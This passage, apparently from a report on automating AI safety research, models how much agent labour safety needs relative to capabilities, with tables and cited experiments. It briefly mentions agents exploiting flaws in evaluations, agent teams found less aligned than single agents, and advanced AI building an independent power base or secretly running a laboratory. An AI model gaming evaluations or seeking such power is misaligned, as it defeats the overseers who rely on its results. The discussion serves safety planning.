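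In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel improved results on three of four tasks. On one task, their average best score was 21% higher than a single agent's, but it rose by only 1.2% during the second half of the budget. Letting the agents communicate didn't remove the plateau. Parallel agents kept improving on only one task, and even there a team whose agents periodically discarded their working history finished 15% ahead of them. So part of the limit comes from how people set up the agents, and better designs could raise it.

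Agents from the same model also tend to have the same ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that language models' ideas cluster in narrow areas, and suggests that adding more agents may not solve this.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested a remedy in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the Anthropic experiment in which nine agents used a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They ran one team without guidance and gave each agent in another team a different, loosely described research direction. The unguided agents soon converged on a few methods, while the guided team improved faster and reached a higher score. Giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse, partly because many of those ideas were also similar to one another.

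Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they assigned five agents different human ideas. Agents that explored more widely didn't score higher either. Perhaps published methods for those failures were already good enough that exploring added little. Sharing results did seem to help. Agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap with a shared forum and 17.1% without it, although each figure comes from a single run.

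Shared mistakes limit the value of extra agents even when they coordinate perfectly. Suppose a company asks many copies of a model to estimate how dangerous a new system is, and averages the answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are as informative as 3.6 independent ones. A thousand copies are as informative as just under 5, and adding more can never raise that number above 5. Trammell similarly suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make agents more varied than people, because a neural network is easier to alter than a brain.

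Large teams of agents may also need closer supervision. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Anthropic researchers found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. If the same holds in safety research, some of the labour a team adds will have to go into checking the team.

### The share that keeps safety in step

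Suppose safety has to improve by m% for every 1% improvement in capabilities. The rule below for how much labour this takes is this report's own derivation. It uses the formula for annual progress, r × E/S, with subscripts s for safety and c for capabilities, and assumes both fields can use all the labour they get.

1. Safety improves at a rate of r_s × E_s/S_s, and capabilities at r_c × E_c/S_c.
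2. Safety keeps in step if its rate is at least m times the rate in capabilities.
3. Rearranging gives the minimum ratio of safety labour to capabilities labour:

E_s/E_c ≥ m × (r_c/r_s) × (S_s/S_c)

If m is 1, r is the same for both fields, and past effort is 5,000 for safety and 200,000 for capabilities, the ratio is 1 to 40, so safety needs about 2.4% of the total labour. The table gives the share under less favourable assumptions.

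| Safety progress needed per 1% in capabilities (m) | Safety's r compared with capabilities' | Safety labour to capabilities labour | Safety's share of all labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Equal | 1 to 40 | 2.4% |
| 3% | Equal | 3 to 40 | 7% |
| 1% | A quarter | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 3% | A quarter | 3 to 10 | 23% |
| 10% | A quarter | 1 to 1 | 50% |

These shares are only enough to preserve today's balance. If safety is already too far behind, it needs more than this to catch up.

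Nobody has measured m, or r in safety. But unlike other comparisons of r, the rule gives the same required share whichever units we choose for safety progress. If we measured safety by the square root of the old measure, r_s and the percentage improvement that safety needs would both halve, leaving the required share unchanged.

Safety's present share of labour is hard to compare with the table. The rough headcounts given earlier imply a share of 9%, with about ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at under 5% of all staff at the highest-scoring of five AI companies and under 1% at the lowest. Those totals include salespeople and lawyers, so safety's share of research staff is higher. Once agents do most of the research, the relevant share will be safety's share of the agents' labour, which could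 be very different from its share of staff.

If safety needs a fixed ratio of labour to capabilities but can absorb only so much, that ratio limits how much capabilities research safety can keep up with. Suppose safety can absorb 5,000 researcher-years a year and needs one unit of labour for every ten in capabilities. It can then keep up with at most 50,000 researcher-years of capabilities work a year. If companies do more than that, a larger safety budget won't help safety catch up. They would have to slow capabilities research or find ways for safety to use more labour.

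### Why the advantage of a young field is temporary

Safety stays a young field only until automated labour exceeds the human labour that came before it. If r is 1 in both fields, safety's fortyfold advantage over capabilities per researcher-year falls to 4.5-fold after each field receives another 50,000 researcher-years, 1.4-fold after 500,000, and 1.04-fold after 5 million.

The long-run result follows from Jones's law. Suppose total labour grows at a steady rate g and safety always gets the same share of it. Labour in both fields then grows at g, and past effort in each field eventually grows at g too. Safety improves at r_s × g a year and capabilities at r_c × g. Neither rate depends on the share, so giving safety 50% of labour instead of 5% permanently raises its level of progress but not its long-run growth rate.

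Safety can therefore keep pace with capabilities indefinitely on a constant share of labour only if its r is at least m times the r of capabilities. If its r is lower, any constant share eventually becomes too small, and how long this takes depends on the share. The next table assumes r = 0.5 for safety, r = 1 for capabilities and m = 1, and counts progress in both fields from the present.

| Safety's constant share of new labour | Progress in capabilities by the time safety falls behind |
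|---|---|
| 9% | 3-fold |
| 50% | 39-fold |
| 90% | 359-fold |

Safety moves ahead at first in all three rows because it starts with little past effort. At a share of 9%, for example, its lead is greatest after 100,000 researcher-years of new capabilities work, when safety has improved 1.73-fold and capabilities 1.5-fold. After 400,000 researcher-years, both have improved 3-fold, and safety is behind from then on. A company that judged its policy by the early results would think that 9% was more than enough.

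Raising safety's share of labour over time can keep the two fields exactly in step for longer. Under the same assumptions, safety needs about 5% of labour at the start, 33% once past effort in capabilities has grown tenfold, and 83% once it has grown a hundredfold. Eventually, a company would need to devote almost all of its labour to safety research.

The ceiling on useful labour makes this worse if it rises more slowly than the labour supply. Safety's long-run growth is then r_s times the growth of the ceiling. How fast the ceiling rises, a question Trammell raises, could therefore matter more for safety than the size of its budget.

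### More capable models enlarge both workforces

Progress in capabilities also produces more and better agents, which both fields can use. If a new model doubles the labour in each field, the ratio between them stays the same, so the required share doesn't change at that moment. But safety's early advantage runs out sooner. In the 9% example, safety falls behind after 400,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, whether that work takes ten years or one.

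This feedback gives companies an argument for delay. If agents will supply ten times as much labour next year, one month of safety research then will equal ten months now. A company could put most of its labour into capabilities first and move the larger workforce to safety later. The plan works only if safety can absorb that much labour quickly, if the new agents are trustworthy enough to do the research, and if the company actually switches. Competitors would have an incentive to keep working on capabilities while it switched.

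The "safety tax" is the amount that people have to invest in safety to stay safe at a given level of capability. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for avoiding an existential catastrophe to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. It should be fairly low for early systems about as capable as people, because they would struggle to build an independent power base or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. It should also be lower for very advanced systems, because by then researchers will have had to develop a good theory of how to build safe ones.

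Automation is also likely to be most uneven in the middle period. AI may by then be superhuman at some kinds of research but not others, and capabilities research has better measures of success than safety research. Cotton-Barratt suspects that researchers need simple measures less as their understanding deepens, so capabilities would lose this advantage later. In the discussion that followed, one critic doubted that very advanced systems would be good at philosophical questions by default, and gave this a 30% to 40% chance even if the systems were trying to do what people want. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in the overall picture either.

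If it is right, m is high on the way to the peak and lower afterwards, so a constant share has to last only until the peak has passed. By one mid-range estimate, algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 3-fold a year. At that rate, a 9% share in the earlier table lasts one year, 50% lasts about three years and 90% lasts more than five. Automation would shorten all three periods, and the high value of m near the peak would shorten them further, so a company may need to build up a lead in safety beforehand.

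Cotton-Barratt therefore favours speeding up the uses of AI that help with safety. Early progress in automating safety research lowers the safety tax, and AI might also help companies and governments agree to a higher one.

### Whether early human work adds to later work or multiplies it

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* argues that if agents will soon do most safety research, the value of the work people do now depends on how human and automated work combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or agents do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the agents' research, so the better they understand the subject, the more they get out of every agent.

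Suppose people do another 500 researcher-years of safety research before agents contribute 50,000. In the additive model, this raises the field's total of 55,000 by about 0.9%. If the extra research instead makes people 10% better at directing agents, it is worth another 5,000 researcher-years, ten times the labour that went into it.

The formula for human-only tasks partly supports the multiplicative model. With unlimited agents, a field's capacity is a fixed multiple of its human labour, so 10% more people can do 10% more research. This holds only while some tasks need people. It also applies only to the people available at the time, so research done years earlier has a multiplying effect only through what those people learned from it, or through the results and tools it left behind.

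Africa takes the multiplicative side, arguing that as research becomes easier to carry out, senior researchers who can choose good directions become much more valuable. Africa would stop funding capacity to implement ideas and would instead invest in those researchers. The experiments give this mixed support. Rough directions helped Wen and colleagues' agents by spreading them across different approaches, but starting from a researcher's idea made no difference to Chen and colleagues' agents. On problems that already have good tests, human judgement about which method to try may not multiply the output of automated labour much.

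Published research seemed to help agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%. At face value, reading earlier work made them about 40% more effective, though this comparison also relies on single runs.

Designing evaluations may be the best use of safety labour. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting their flaws. Agents can usefully spend hundreds of hours working towards a single good evaluation, but if the evaluation is poor, all of that work is misdirected. When they tried one of their agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise.

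A reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* favours work on supervising powerful models over direct research on any one safety problem. Better supervision would let companies use stronger agents at the same level of risk, which would help research on every safety problem. The essay's author objects that nobody can measure that risk scientifically without the kind of fundamental progress that direct research is meant to bring.

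The same commenter also recommended work on problems that agents will find hard to speed up, such as very conceptual questions and policy, and on problems that a few years of effort might make easier for agents, such as the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work. If people can make a vague problem precise before the agents arrive, many agents can work on it at once, and safety can absorb more of the labour it is given.
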